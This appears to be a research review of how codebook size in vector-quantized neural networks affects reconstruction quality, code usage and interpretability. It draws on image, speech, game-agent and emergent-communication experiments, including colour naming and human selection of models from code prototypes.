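In theory, the best achievable loss never rises as a codebook grows, but the performance of trained networks often improves up to some codebook size and then gets worse. Experiments with images and speech help explain why. Some experiments also compare the codes with phonemes or objects, and whether a larger codebook looks more meaningful depends on the scoring method.

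### Image codebooks that stop improving

*Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) compares vector quantization (VQ) with finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which has no learned codebook, at a range of codebook sizes. In FSQ, the encoder outputs $d$ numbers, usually fewer than ten. A squashing function keeps each number within a fixed range, and the model rounds it to one of $L$ levels, which gives $L^d$ possible codes. The number of levels can also vary, so four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 codes, which can replace a VQ codebook of 1,024. The rounding step still needs the straight-through estimator, but FSQ needs no codebook or commitment loss because it has no code vectors to train.

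Mentzer and colleagues trained VQ and FSQ models on small photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They scored the rebuilt images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs; lower is better. VQ scored slightly better than FSQ with small codebooks, but its score was best at $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ codes and got worse with larger codebooks. FSQ kept improving as the codebook grew.

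The VQ score and codebook use both changed direction at 2,048 codes. VQ models with larger codebooks used less than half of their codes and never more than about 1,024, so they used no more codes than the model with 2,048. FSQ used more than 32,768 codes out of 65,536.

These systems also generate new images, using a second model that learns to predict codes. The FID of the generated images stopped improving at about 4,096 codes, even with FSQ. Mentzer and colleagues also found that the number of bits the second model needed to encode the codes kept rising with codebook size. The best size therefore depends partly on what uses the codes afterwards.

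### Why codes go unused

The unused codes in the large VQ models are an example of codebook collapse. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* points out that in a large codebook, some codes will inevitably not be the nearest to any encoder output, so they go unused. The codes in use also follow the encoder's outputs as these change during training, while the unused codes stay where they were.

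*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) finds that standard training avoids collapse only if the codes start out spread roughly like the encoder's outputs. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) address collapse by also moving the codes that the encoder did not select. One method passes some of the encoder's drift on to these codes, and the other transforms the whole codebook at once. Both methods led to nearly complete codebook use on a set of face photographs.

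Codebook collapse can leave almost all codes unused. One of Mentzer and colleagues' VQ models estimates depth from a photograph using a codebook of 4,096 codes. Training normally includes a step that replaces unused codes with slightly altered copies of popular ones. The model used 99% of its codebook with this step, but only 0.78%, or about 32 codes, without it. Removing the step raised the error only from 0.468 to 0.490, although the depth maps had jagged edges.

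The loss may have been so small because the depth task doesn't need many codes. Another possible explanation is that the encoder and decoder in this family of models can also receive the original photograph, so information can bypass the codes. On a different task, labelling every object in a scene, removing that extra input cut the VQ model's score from 43.4 to 39.0.

A nominal codebook size of 4,096 would mislead an overseer as well as a designer. The overseer would expect to spend weeks learning the codes, when a dictionary of 32 entries would cover everything the model sends in testing. However, a code unused in testing may still appear on an unusual input, and the overseer would have no earlier examples to help interpret it.

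### Image sweeps with collapse under control

If collapse causes the reversal in VQ models, preventing it should let larger codebooks help again. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) tested codebooks of 1,024 to 8,192 codes on ImageNet. They initialized the codes with encoder outputs and reset any code the model had barely used in the last ten training batches. They also kept the code vectors short, because long ones made collapse worse.

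The table compares two designs. The first describes an image with a single grid of 64 × 64 codes. The second adds a coarser grid of 32 × 32 codes and gives each grid its own codebook, half the size of the first design's, so that a reader would have the same total number of dictionary entries to learn. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is higher when the rebuilt image matches the original more closely, and a gain of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold drop in squared error. The nominal capacities are calculated from the grid and codebook sizes.

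| Total codes to learn | One grid: bits per image | One grid: PSNR (dB) | Two grids: bits per image | Two grids: PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40,960 | 34.1 | 46,080 | 34.5 |
| 2,048 | 45,056 | 34.5 | 51,200 | 34.9 |
| 4,096 | 49,152 | 35.0 | 56,320 | 35.4 |
| 8,192 | 53,248 | 35.3 | 61,440 | 35.8 |

Each increase in codebook size improved results, with no peak at 2,048, but the gains were modest. With one grid, a codebook eight times as large reduced the squared error by only about a quarter.

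Reyhanian and Wiskott conclude that the second grid isn't needed, since the two designs perform about equally well. The two-grid model is ahead by 0.4 or 0.5 dB in every row, but it also sends 25% more codes per image. The gap almost disappears when the nominal capacities are similar, with one grid at 45,056 bits and two grids at 46,080 bits both scoring 34.5 dB. This suggests that the total number of bits matters more for reconstruction than how they are split between codebook size and message length. Neither design would suit a human reader, who would have to read at least 4,096 codes per image.

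*LGQ* (2026) extends the range of sizes tested, using a different method to learn the codebook. From 4,096 to 65,536 codes, its models used every code and reconstruction FID fell steadily from 16.91 to 10.72. The larger codebooks also trained for longer, because each needed extra time before all its codes were in use, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement. Still, the peak at 2,048 codes in the 2023 experiment looks like a failure of training rather than a limit on how many codes are useful for images.

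### A speech codec with a peak at 8,192

Quality can fall as the codebook grows even when the model uses more codes. *UMelCodec* (Du, Ai and Ling, 2026) describes a speech compressor that sends 25 codes per second from a single codebook. An automatic estimate of listening quality generally improved with codebook size up to 8,192, where the model used every code. At 16,384 it used about 70% of them, or roughly 11,500 codes, and quality fell slightly.

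But 70% of 16,384 is about 11,500 codes, 40% more than the smaller codebook had in total. The model used more codes and still did slightly worse. Du and colleagues suggest that many of the extra codes were redundant or rarely selected. Their measure can't confirm this, because it counts a code as used if it appears even once in the test set. In *BEST-STD2.0* (2025), which also studies speech codes, k-means codebooks were used less evenly, relative to the maximum possible, as they grew from 1,024 to 4,096 codes.

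### Four scores for the same speech codes

A codebook that makes reconstructed speech sound better is not necessarily easier to interpret. Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* by varying the codebook size from 32 to 1,024 in two very different models and comparing the codes with phonemes.

The first model reconstructs speech from its codes. Higy and colleagues trained it on about 15 hours of recordings by more than 100 speakers. The second model matches spoken captions to photographs, and they trained it on about 34 hours of captions for 6,000 images. Its speech encoder has four recurrent layers, which process a recording step by step, and they placed the codebook after the first, second or third layer. They trained every version three times from different random starting points. They also scored untrained networks,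 since even an untrained network's codes can contain some information about the sound.

They used four scores:

- **Diagnostic classifier:** a simple classifier tries to predict the phoneme at each moment from the code.
- **Normalized mutual information (NMI):** this is the information that codes and phonemes share, divided by the average of their entropies.
- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA):** for many pairs of recordings, the researchers count how many edits turn one code sequence into the other, relative to length. They do the same for the phoneme transcripts and calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances.
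- **ABX:** given two recordings of "beg" and one of "bag", the two recordings of "beg" should have more similar code sequences. The test uses many such triples, each made of clips only three phonemes long.

The scores disagreed about whether larger codebooks are better.

| Score | Model that matches captions to images | Model that rebuilds speech |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | Larger codebooks tend to do better | Size has little effect |
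| NMI | Larger codebooks tend to do better | Size has little effect |
| RSA | Medium sizes do best after the first layer | Smaller codebooks do better |
| ABX | Size has a weak effect that varies by layer | Smaller codebooks do better; 1,024 codes score about the same as an untrained network |

The classifier and NMI agree because they measure nearly the same thing when the input is a single code. The classifier is like a reader who looks up each code in a complete dictionary. If a phoneme has five codes, the reader needs five entries but still gets the right answer.

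RSA is stricter because its edit count treats any two different codes as equally different. If the model uses different codes for the same sounds, two recordings of the same sentence look unrelated, so this fragmentation lowers the score. Information about anything other than phonemes, such as who is speaking, also lowers it. RSA more closely reflects how easily a reader without a dictionary could notice that two messages mean the same thing.

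Some of the disagreement comes from the length of the clips. In the caption model, ABX scores correlated at only 0.16 with RSA scores for whole recordings, but at 0.93 with RSA scores for three-phoneme clips. A short clip contains few codes, so with 1,024 to choose from, two recordings of the same three sounds may have none in common, which puts the distance between them at the maximum. Higy and colleagues confirmed that most distances are near the maximum when clips are short and codebooks are large. They advise using NMI or a classifier to compare codebook sizes on short clips.

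Clip length can't explain the results for the model that rebuilds speech, where ABX and whole-recording RSA agree closely (0.93). In that model, larger codebooks seemed to produce sequences that match phonemes less well, even though each code was about as informative as with smaller codebooks.

The position of the codebook mattered as much as its size. As measured by the classifier, codes after the third layer of the caption model were much less informative about phonemes than codes after the first or second. The model retrieved the right image most accurately with the codebook after the first layer, and larger codebooks improved retrieval. Only first-layer codebooks with 512 or 1,024 codes outperformed a model with no discrete bottleneck.

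Even the best codes were far from a one-to-one match with speech sounds. The highest RSA correlation was about 0.3, and the highest NMI was slightly above 0.25 out of a maximum of 1.

### Do larger codebooks let the speaker's voice through?

Some designers want the codes to leave out part of the input. A voice converter makes one person's words sound as if another person had said them, so the codes should contain the words but not the voice. The converter in *AVQVC* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes the words from the codes and estimates the voice from the average difference between the encoder's outputs and the codes. It then combines one speaker's codes with another speaker's voice estimate.

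Twelve listeners rated the naturalness of the converted speech and its similarity to the target voice. Both ratings were highest with 512 codes and fell with larger codebooks. Tang and colleagues suspect that an overly large codebook inevitably captures some of the original speaker's timbre (the quality that makes a voice recognisable), but they did not test this by checking whether anyone could identify the speaker from the codes.

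Higy and colleagues did run such a check, training a classifier to identify the speaker from how often each code occurred. With the bottleneck after the first layer of the caption model, larger codebooks contained more information about the speaker, as Tang and colleagues' explanation would predict. With the bottleneck after the third layer, the codes contained almost no information about the speaker.

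The speech system in *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, which covers four Indian languages, provides evidence against a general rule that larger codebooks leak more of the speaker's voice. Its codes come from a late layer of a speech model. For Bengali, going from 500 codes to 10,000 cut the share of wrongly transcribed words from 60% to 25%, but the rebuilt speech sounded only slightly more like the original speaker. Its similarity score rose from 0.16 to 0.19, while real recordings of the same speaker score 0.72. A classifier applied directly to the codes might detect more of the voice than the rebuilt speech reveals. Even so, these results suggest that what leaks through a codebook depends heavily on which layer it reads from, not just on its size.

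Most of the extra codes in that system seem to separate languages and finer differences in sound. With 500 codes, the long "a" vowel had the same most common code in all four languages. With 10,000, each language had its own, which helps a reader identify the language but fragments the vowel across several codes. The smaller codebook also merged distinct sounds, with one code being the most common for both "l" and "s" in Telugu.

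Zhang, Shen and Sun (2025) show in *AtomDisc* how to test whether the difference between two apparently duplicate codes affects a model's predictions. Their model gives each atom in a molecule a code, and hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) can get code 338, mostly when they are exposed to the surrounding liquid, or code 319, typically when ring structures partly shield them. Switching to code 338 raised a molecule's predicted solubility in water and switching to code 319 lowered it, as a chemist would expect. A reader who merged the two entries to shorten the dictionary would therefore lose information about a group's exposure that affects the prediction.

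### A game-playing agent with 512 codes

*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) tests whether codes help an overseer see what an agent is responding to and what it predicts will happen next. The agent studied, IRIS, learns a model of its environment. It converts each frame of a game into codes from a codebook of 512, and a transformer (the type of network used in language models) learns to predict the codes that follow. If the codes stood for recognisable things, a person could read these predictions.

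Eaton and colleagues trained IRIS on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and recorded 127,434 steps of play over 714 episodes. For each code in each frame, they used Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the parts of the image that seemed to influence the code most. They discarded about 90% of the heatmaps because they were zero everywhere. The remaining 205,231 heatmaps covered 477 of the 512 codes.

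They then cut out the highlighted parts of the frames and used a standard image-recognition network to measure how similar each code's cut-outs were to one another. Most codes scored little better than randomly chosen cut-outs. Only a few were consistent, including codes for grass, water, stone and the numbers in the agent's inventory, and even these had exceptions.

Eaton and colleagues looked at the pairs of codes that most often appeared together, in case meaning lies in combinations of codes. The top two pairs had very consistent cut-outs, but every joint appearance of one pair came from a single episode, in which neighbouring frames look alike anyway. Each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of frames.

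They attribute this to training, which requires the codes to rebuild the whole image together but never requires a code to stand for one object. The encoder is also deep enough that each output vector can depend on the entire frame, so information about one object can be spread over many codes, and one code can contain information about several objects.

Codes that describe only their own part of an image may still not be meaningful. Mentzer and colleagues joined the codes for the top half of one photograph to those for the bottom half of another, and the decoder blended the two halves smoothly. The codes therefore seem to describe mostly their own regions, but the researchers found no evidence that any particular code stood for a fixed visual concept.

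The Crafter experiment is good evidence that a discrete bottleneck doesn't automatically produce readable codes, but it is weak evidence about codebook size because all the results come from a codebook of 512 codes. A codebook of 64 might merge more objects into each code, and one of 4,096 might have a cleaner code for each object or several codes for each.

The measure is also indirect. The network that compared the cut-outs was trained on photographs, so it may judge game graphics poorly. A code that stood for a situation, such as being surrounded by obstacles, would look inconsistent because its cut-outs would show different things. Eaton and colleagues didn't replace codes to see whether the agent's predictions or actions changed as expected, which would have been a more direct test.

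Nobody appears to have published a reply to the study or repeated it with other codebook sizes. Eaton and colleagues suggest that training needs something extra to align the codes with meaningful things, and later work on video is consistent with this. *TrackTok* (2026) examines two existing video models and finds that most parts of the message describe a fixed patch of the screen, whatever is in it. Adding a component that groups content by meaning made parts of the message follow objects instead, and without it they went back to describing fixed patches. These results are about positions in the message, not codebook entries, so they don't directly test the explanation for IRIS.

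### What reconstruction scores say about meaning

If a decoder that receives only the codes accurately rebuilds a detail it could not have guessed, the codes together must contain that detail. PSNR can provide evidence of this because it compares each image with its own original. FID can't, because it only compares statistics across sets of images, so a decoder can score well by inventing plausible textures. A poor score is also ambiguous, since either the codes or the decoder could be the cause.

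Neither score shows which code contains which detail. Mentzer and colleagues drew codes at random, in proportion to how often each occurs, and decoded them. Both VQ and FSQ produced what they call a "soup of patches". They conclude that individual codes do not represent very abstract concepts, and that an image depends on the combination of codes and on the decoder. This also weakens the case that FSQ's codes are easier to interpret because there are few levels to learn. The 1,000-code version has only $8+5+5+5 = 23$, but that helps a reader only if each number has a meaning of its own, and nothing in training ensures this.

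Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, scored the codes of five released image models against labels for objects and their parts. The average purity for parts was 4.4% for a model with 1,024 codes, and 4.2%, 5.7% and 7.0% for three models with 16,384. Codebook size evidently doesn't determine purity, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the models also differ in training data and resolution. The figures are low partly because the method counts parts anywhere in the image, not just where the code applies.

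Fragmentation was severe in all five models. On average, less than 0.5% of a part's occurrences went to the same code. The models also used their codes much more evenly than people use words. Giving common codes shorter labels saved only 3% of the bits, compared with 35% for ordinary text. Even use is good for capacity, but it leaves a reader without a small core vocabulary that covers most messages.

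How meaningful the codes are may depend more on what the decoder has to rebuild than on how well it rebuilds it. *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation* (2024) compares VQGAN, which learns to rebuild images, with VQ-KD, which learns to rebuild the features from an image-understanding network. In a plot of four categories, including golden retrievers and pirate ships, VQGAN's codes were each shared by several categories, while VQ-KD's features grouped by category. Four categories are a small sample, but one would expect this difference, because a network that has to rebuild pixels needs codes for colours and textures, which many kinds of object share.

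Codebook size can also vary within a message. *Taming the Entropy Cliff* (2026) describes an image model whose first code has two options, with larger codebooks at later positions. A simple classifier identified the image category 43.8% of the time from the encoder's features at the first 10 of 256 positions, compared with 27.1% when every position had the same codebook size. With features from all 256 positions, the two designs were almost equal, at 48.8% and 48.0%.

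A small codebook at the start of a message seems to push the encoder to put general information first, so a reader might not need to read the rest. However, the classifier used the encoder's features from before quantization, and the first code carries at most one bit. The result therefore doesn't establish how much a person could learn from the first ten codes.

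## Experiments that penalise information instead of fixing the codebook size

In the experiments so far, the designer set the codebook size before training. The alternative is to supply more codes than the network needs and penalise the information it sends. As the penalty rises, the network should stop using some of its codes, so one training run can produce a series of models that each use fewer codes than the last.

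*Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind, the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB). It also rewards codes that let a listener work out what the sender saw, which encourages codes with recognisable meanings.

### Utility, complexity and informativeness

VQ-VIB trains three networks together. A speaker receives an input $x$ and sends a code. A listener receives the code, and in some tasks a view of its own, then takes an action $y$. A decoder receives only the code and tries to rebuild the input as $\hat{x}$. Apart from some terms that train the codebook, the networks maximise

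$$\lambda_U\, \mathbb{E}[U(x,y)] - \lambda_I\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2\big] - \lambda_C\, I(X;Z)$$

where the designer chooses the three weights $\lambda$. The first term, utility, is the score for the listener's action. The second is the decoder's error, and a low error means that the code is informative even to a listener with no particular task. The third is the complexity of the messages.

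Complexity is hard to compute when the encoder is a neural network, so VQ-VIB penalises an upper bound on it. The encoder outputs a bell curve instead of a single vector, draws a random vector from that curve, and sends the code nearest to that vector. The penalty measures how far the curve is from a fixed standard curve. If the encoder output the standard curve for every input, the penalty would be zero, but the messages would carry no information about the input. The randomness makes messages harder for people to read, because the same input can get different codes on different occasions. People's own naming varies in a similar way, as when they call a shade "orange" one day and "red" the next.

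Utility and informativeness can conflict. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who has only two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. The most useful two words for the task are "straight" and "veering". The most informative two words each cover half the circle, which gives the driver a better estimate of the angle but may not separate straight from veering.

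Information measures don't depend on what the codes mean, but the decoder's error partly makes up for this. Suppose four equally common shades of grey lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a brightness scale, and the speaker has two codes that each cover two shades. All three ways of pairing the shades have a complexity of 1 bit. The decoder's best guess for each code is the average of its two shades. Pairing neighbours (1 with 2, and 3 with 4) gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives an error of 1, and pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 gives 1.25. The informativeness term therefore favours pairing neighbours, which gives codes for "dark" and "light" that a person could learn at once.

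However, this term can't prevent scrambled messages, since the decoder can learn to undo the scrambling. It also depends on how the input represents similarity. The colour experiments use CIELAB, a coordinate system in which nearby points look alike to people, but few other inputs come in a form like this.

The VQ-VIB encoder seems to place codes with similar meanings near each other. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the work, compared the distance between pairs of code vectors with the distance between the colours they described. A straight-line fit explained 97% of the variation for VQ-VIB, compared with 76% for a speaker that sends unrelated symbols. The random sampling may be responsible, because a sample sometimes lands nearest to a neighbouring code, and this does less harm if neighbouring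 codes have similar meanings. An overseer could then map the codes and guess an unfamiliar code's meaning from the codes around it.

### Colour words as codes

Colour is a good test because the World Color Survey records in detail how speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies name 330 colour chips. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) compared such naming systems with the information bottleneck bound, which is the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. It found that languages come close to the bound, and that small changes in a single trade-off parameter account for much of the variation between them. A replication in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (2022) found the same pattern, with languages clustering towards the low-complexity end of the bound.

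Ordinary colour words may behave like codes from a bottleneck that penalises complexity. Giving each of 330 colour chips its own name would take $\log_2 330$, or about 8.4 bits, if all chips were equally common. Languages typically have only a few colour terms, and speakers accept the loss of detail. Colour vocabularies therefore give designers a rough benchmark, since a codebook with many more distinctions than people make in the same domain would force readers to learn new ones. Languages differ in complexity, so the benchmark doesn't set a single target size.

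A naming system can be near the bound and still differ from human ones. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) used generic methods to train networks to play a colour-discrimination game, with no explicit penalty on information. The networks' naming systems balanced accuracy and complexity in a very similar way to human languages, and this similarity depended on the messages being discrete. But the networks' colour categories did not always match human ones.

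Tucker and colleagues' 2022 experiments used a similar game. The speaker sees a slightly noisy version of a target colour and sends one of 330 codes, and the listener has to pick the target from two colours. After training the networks to play well, the researchers slowly raised the complexity penalty. The speaker used fewer and fewer codes, and the naming systems along the way stayed close to the bound and resembled those of real languages. In the 2025 version, at a low-complexity setting, the speaker used only five codes, in a pattern similar to colour naming in Ifugao, a language of the Philippines.

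The measure of resemblance was the average distance from each human language to the closest artificial system, so a lower score means a closer resemblance. VQ-VIB scored 0.16 in 2022, while the same architecture trained only for utility scored 0.42. Systems computed to lie exactly on the efficiency bound scored 0.18, so perfect efficiency did not make them more human-like than VQ-VIB's systems.

The 2025 paper comes closest to comparing a penalty with a fixed codebook size. Tucker and colleagues trained a standard VQ-VAE and a speaker with unrelated symbols, and could vary their complexity only by changing the codebook size. These scored 0.38 and 0.42, compared with 0.15 for VQ-VIB, where lower is better. The fixed-size models also lacked the informativeness term, so the gap could come from that or from the missing penalty. Methods that produce a wide range of systems also have an advantage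 on this score, because each language has more candidates to match.

Later work reached similar results with different methods. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, combined communication with iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the one before. Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, gave the speaker the context as well as the target, so it could choose words to suit the situation. They found that human-like vocabularies emerge when training combines the needs of each situation with general limits on information.

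### An entropy penalty on three image datasets

A simpler set of codes might also make a new task easier to learn from a few examples. *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (Peng, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three image collections: FashionMNIST (10 types of clothing), CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) and iNaturalist (1,010 species).

They first trained an encoder to support classification into these detailed categories, using a codebook of 1,000 codes, or 2,000 for iNaturalist. They then raised a penalty step by step until the codes carried no useful information, saving copies of the encoder along the way. For each copy, they used between one and 50 labelled examples per category to train a new predictor to sort the images into broader categories, such as living and non-living things, from the codes alone.

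Their encoder is a variant of VQ-VIB. It outputs a single vector $h(x)$ and then chooses a code at random, with nearer codes more likely:

$$p(z=j \mid x) \propto e^{-\lVert h(x)-e_j\rVert^2}$$

Peng and colleagues penalised the entropy of this choice, and for comparison they also tried penalising complexity. The two penalties sound similar but have opposite effects on randomness. The complexity bound for this encoder works out as

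$$\log_2 K - H(Z \mid X)$$

so the network can lower it by choosing codes more randomly, without giving any of them up. The entropy penalty, as the paper's formula defines it, applies to $H(Z \mid X)$ itself and rewards a network for always giving an input the same code.

That reward alone would not force the network to use fewer codes, because an encoder with 1,000 codes and no randomness would receive the full reward. In the experiments, the number of codes in use still fell, eventually to one, possibly because the encoder can only be consistent where no other code is close by, which reduces the reward for using crowded parts of the codebook.

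By contrast, raising the complexity penalty in the original VQ-VIB did not reduce the number of codes in use. The decoded picture for each code became a blur, because the code could stand for almost any input. A reader would much rather have a few clear codes than many blurred ones, even if the two sets carry the same information. The entropy penalty also led to more accurate predictions. On a 20-way CIFAR100 task with one label per class, the best accuracy was about 38% with the entropy penalty and 14% with the complexity penalty in the same architecture.

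The table shows how accuracy changed as the entropy penalty made the codes simpler, with one labelled example per category.

| Dataset | New task | Accuracy as the codes got simpler |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Tops, shoes or other | Rose to about 70%, then fell |
| CIFAR100 | Living or non-living | Rose to about 70%, then fell |
| CIFAR100 | 20 groups of objects | Fell steadily |
| iNaturalist | Animals, plants or fungi | Rose, then fell |

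Performance on FashionMNIST rose and then fell as the codes got simpler. The most complex encoders had several codes for some types of clothing, including separate codes for two kinds of handbag. The predictor was given only three labelled images in all, so most codes had no label and it had to guess what they meant. With fewer codes, each label covered more images, which improved performance. When the codes got simpler still, a single code stood for T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses. The task counts the first four as tops but dresses as "other", so the predictor could not classify them all correctly.

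The steady fall on the 20-way task shows that simpler codes help only if they merge inputs that the task groups together. Peng and colleagues point out that some of the 20 groups are hard to tell apart by eye, and that two of them contain different kinds of vehicle. An encoder that merges similar-looking images is unlikely to reproduce those groups. Living and non-living things are easier to separate. On iNaturalist, a low-complexity encoder used only two codes, which roughly separated plants from animals.

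With more labels, simple codes lost their advantage. At 50 examples per category, the most complex encoders did nearly as well as any on the FashionMNIST task, and the rise on the living/non-living task had flattened. When labels were plentiful, a model with continuous representations was best at identifying all 1,010 species, because the discrete encoders had discarded details the task required. The best size for task performance therefore depends on both the task and the amount of labelled data.

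Peng and colleagues also tried describing each image with two or four codes instead of one. This let the decoder rebuild images more accurately but made the new task harder to learn. Four codes from a codebook of 1,000 allow a trillion messages, so a predictor trained on a handful of examples will rarely see the same message twice. Also, nothing in the training gives each position a meaning that the predictor could learn separately.

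A predictor with three labels is in a similar position to an overseer who has looked up three codes and has to interpret the rest. The comparison is loose, since a person, unlike the predictor, can recognise a picture of a handbag, but it suggests that a detailed codebook is harder to use for anyone who hasn't had time to learn it.

### Choosing a model from pictures of its codes

A designer with plenty of labels can find the best encoder by testing each one on held-out examples. Peng and colleagues found this method unreliable with five or fewer labels per category. On FashionMNIST with two labels per category, for example, choosing the encoder by holding one label back for testing gave 73% accuracy on average, while the right level of complexity gave over 80%. They therefore tested whether people could choose the encoder instead.

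Eighty people, recruited online and divided into four groups of 20, each chose among four saved copies of a model trained on FashionMNIST: one from near the start of training, one with the lowest reconstruction error, one with intermediate error, and one from the end, when the penalty was highest. Some people saw prototypes, the pictures the decoder produces from each code. Others saw only a graph of the reconstruction error. The models used either the new encoder with its entropy penalty or the original VQ-VIB with its complexity penalty.

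Everyone answered three questions, each about a different way of grouping the clothes. The most detailed model was the right choice for the ten original categories and for three arbitrary groups, one of which combined pullovers, dresses and sneakers. A simpler model was best only when the groups were tops, shoes and other.

| Model and display | Tops, shoes, other | Ten original categories | Three arbitrary groups |
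|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty, prototypes | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Entropy penalty, error graph | 10% | 70% | 85% |
| Original VQ-VIB, prototypes | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Original VQ-VIB, error graph | 10% | 80% | 85% |

On the question about tops, shoes and other, random guessing would score 25%. People who saw only the error graph scored lower, mostly because they picked the model with the lowest error. Prototypes helped only for models trained with the entropy penalty, which fits the finding that the other penalty leaves many blurred codes in use.

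The 55% and 10% success rates correspond to 11 and two people out of 20. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The paper's table gives a standard error of 0.06 for the 55% figure, but with 20 people it should be about 0.11, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

The instructions also helped. Peng and colleagues told participants to look for the display with the fewest representations that could still separate the categories, and worked through two examples. Participants who saw prototypes could apply this rule directly, but those who saw an error graph had no representations to count. Participants weren't just picking the smallest set with at least three codes, though, because that would have given the wrong answer for the arbitrary groups, where 90% answered correctly.

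The study tested whether people can choose a model, which is easier than overseeing one. No one had to find a fault, such as a code that also covered an unrelated item, or predict what the model would do with a new image. The prototypes might not even have revealed such a fault, because a single decoded picture doesn't show the range of inputs that share a code. Garg and colleagues' annotators had a task closer to oversight, because they had to predict a model's answers from word clouds.

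### Matching the level of detail in English

The 2025 experiments used 25,000 photographs instead of colours, each with about 36 English names given by different people. As before, a speaker described a target image and a listener had to pick it out. Tucker and colleagues kept a small complexity penalty fixed and varied the weight on informativeness. They trained on images with a fifth of the 442 most common names, and tested on images that nobody had given any of those names.

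More informative codes helped the listener identify unfamiliar kinds of object. With a low weight on informativeness, many common codes stood mostly for shirts, so the speaker had several near-synonyms and few codes for anything else. With a higher weight, more specific codes appeared, such as ones for donuts and horses. Here, a richer set of messages reduced both merging and duplication.

The researchers then compared the codes with GloVe, a set of word vectors in which related English words tend to lie close together. They took 100 images and checked whether pairs with similar codes also had names with similar vectors. The correlation was close to zero for uninformative codes, peaked when the codes were about as informative as English names, and fell as they became more informative. Performance on unfamiliar images did not fall in the same way. This is good evidence that the best amount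 of information for a task can exceed the amount that best matches human categories.

Another test gave a weaker version of this result. Tucker and colleagues fitted a linear translation between the codes and the word vectors, so that a simulated English speaker could direct the trained listener. The listener's accuracy rose as the codes became more informative, then levelled off once they were about as informative as English. The extra detail beyond that point did not lower accuracy, but an English speaker could not use it.

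Nobody read the codes in either test, and similarity to word vectors is only a proxy for legibility. The location of the peak also depends on the naming task, in which people named a single object, usually at an everyday level of detail such as "bird" or "duck". Someone checking a medical scan or a piece of code might want much finer distinctions.

Longer messages improved performance in this setting. With four codes per message, the listener found an unfamiliar target among 32 images about 60% of the time, more than three times the rate for a speaker with unrelated symbols. But Tucker and colleagues found that the larger number of possible messages made communication less human-like. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer messages were harder to learn from. The results probably differ because Tucker's listener trained with the speaker from the start, whereas Peng's predictor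 had no earlier exposure to the codes and only a few labels to learn from. A human reader would usually be in the predictor's position.

More capacity can also hurt performance when information passes through a chain of listeners. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, simulated learners who each see one new piece of evidence and pass their beliefs to the next generation through a channel with limited capacity. After 20 generations, chains that passed on two or three bits did worse than chains that passed on nothing. Extra capacity began to help at around five bits and made little difference beyond nine. The theorem that the best achievable loss never rises with capacity still holds, because each channel in the simulation minimises the error of a single handover, not the error at the end of the chain. The simulation models how knowledge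 builds up across generations and does not test whether anyone could read the messages.

### A price on communication inside a vision transformer

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) applies a similar penalty to messages between parts of a single network, a small vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them in parallel, and information passes between patches only through components called attention heads. Murphy put a bottleneck on each of the network's 36 heads and penalised the information passing through it.

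The bottleneck has the same form as the first half of VQ-VIB. Each head's message becomes a normal distribution, and the penalty is its distance from a standard normal distribution. There is no codebook, so the messages are continuous rather than discrete. The experiment still shows how penalising information affects a network's internal communication.

Murphy trained the models to sort photographs into 100 categories. A model with no communication between patches got 69.2% right, and an ordinary vision transformer got 78.2%. The models with an information penalty covered most of the range between these scores. Communicating about one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and about one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more. Even with the penalty set to zero, the modified model stayed about a point below the ordinary one, perhaps because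 of the added bottlenecks.

At a penalty of 10, only one head still sent any information. That head, or one with much the same function, was also active at a penalty of 4, along with three others. Fourteen heads were active at a penalty of 1, and all 36 at 0.01. In the single-head model, the message was effectively one number, positive or negative, so Murphy could collect the patches that produced extreme values and look for a pattern.

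The head seemed to respond when a patch was part of a repeated texture. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch into other parts of the same image. Increasing the number of copies from 4 to 16 to 64 moved the message further in the same direction for a wide variety of patches. Two more models trained from different random starts also developed a head that appeared to detect repetition. This is stronger evidence than the prototypes in Peng and colleagues' study, because Murphy used the interpretation to predict how the message would change and then checked.

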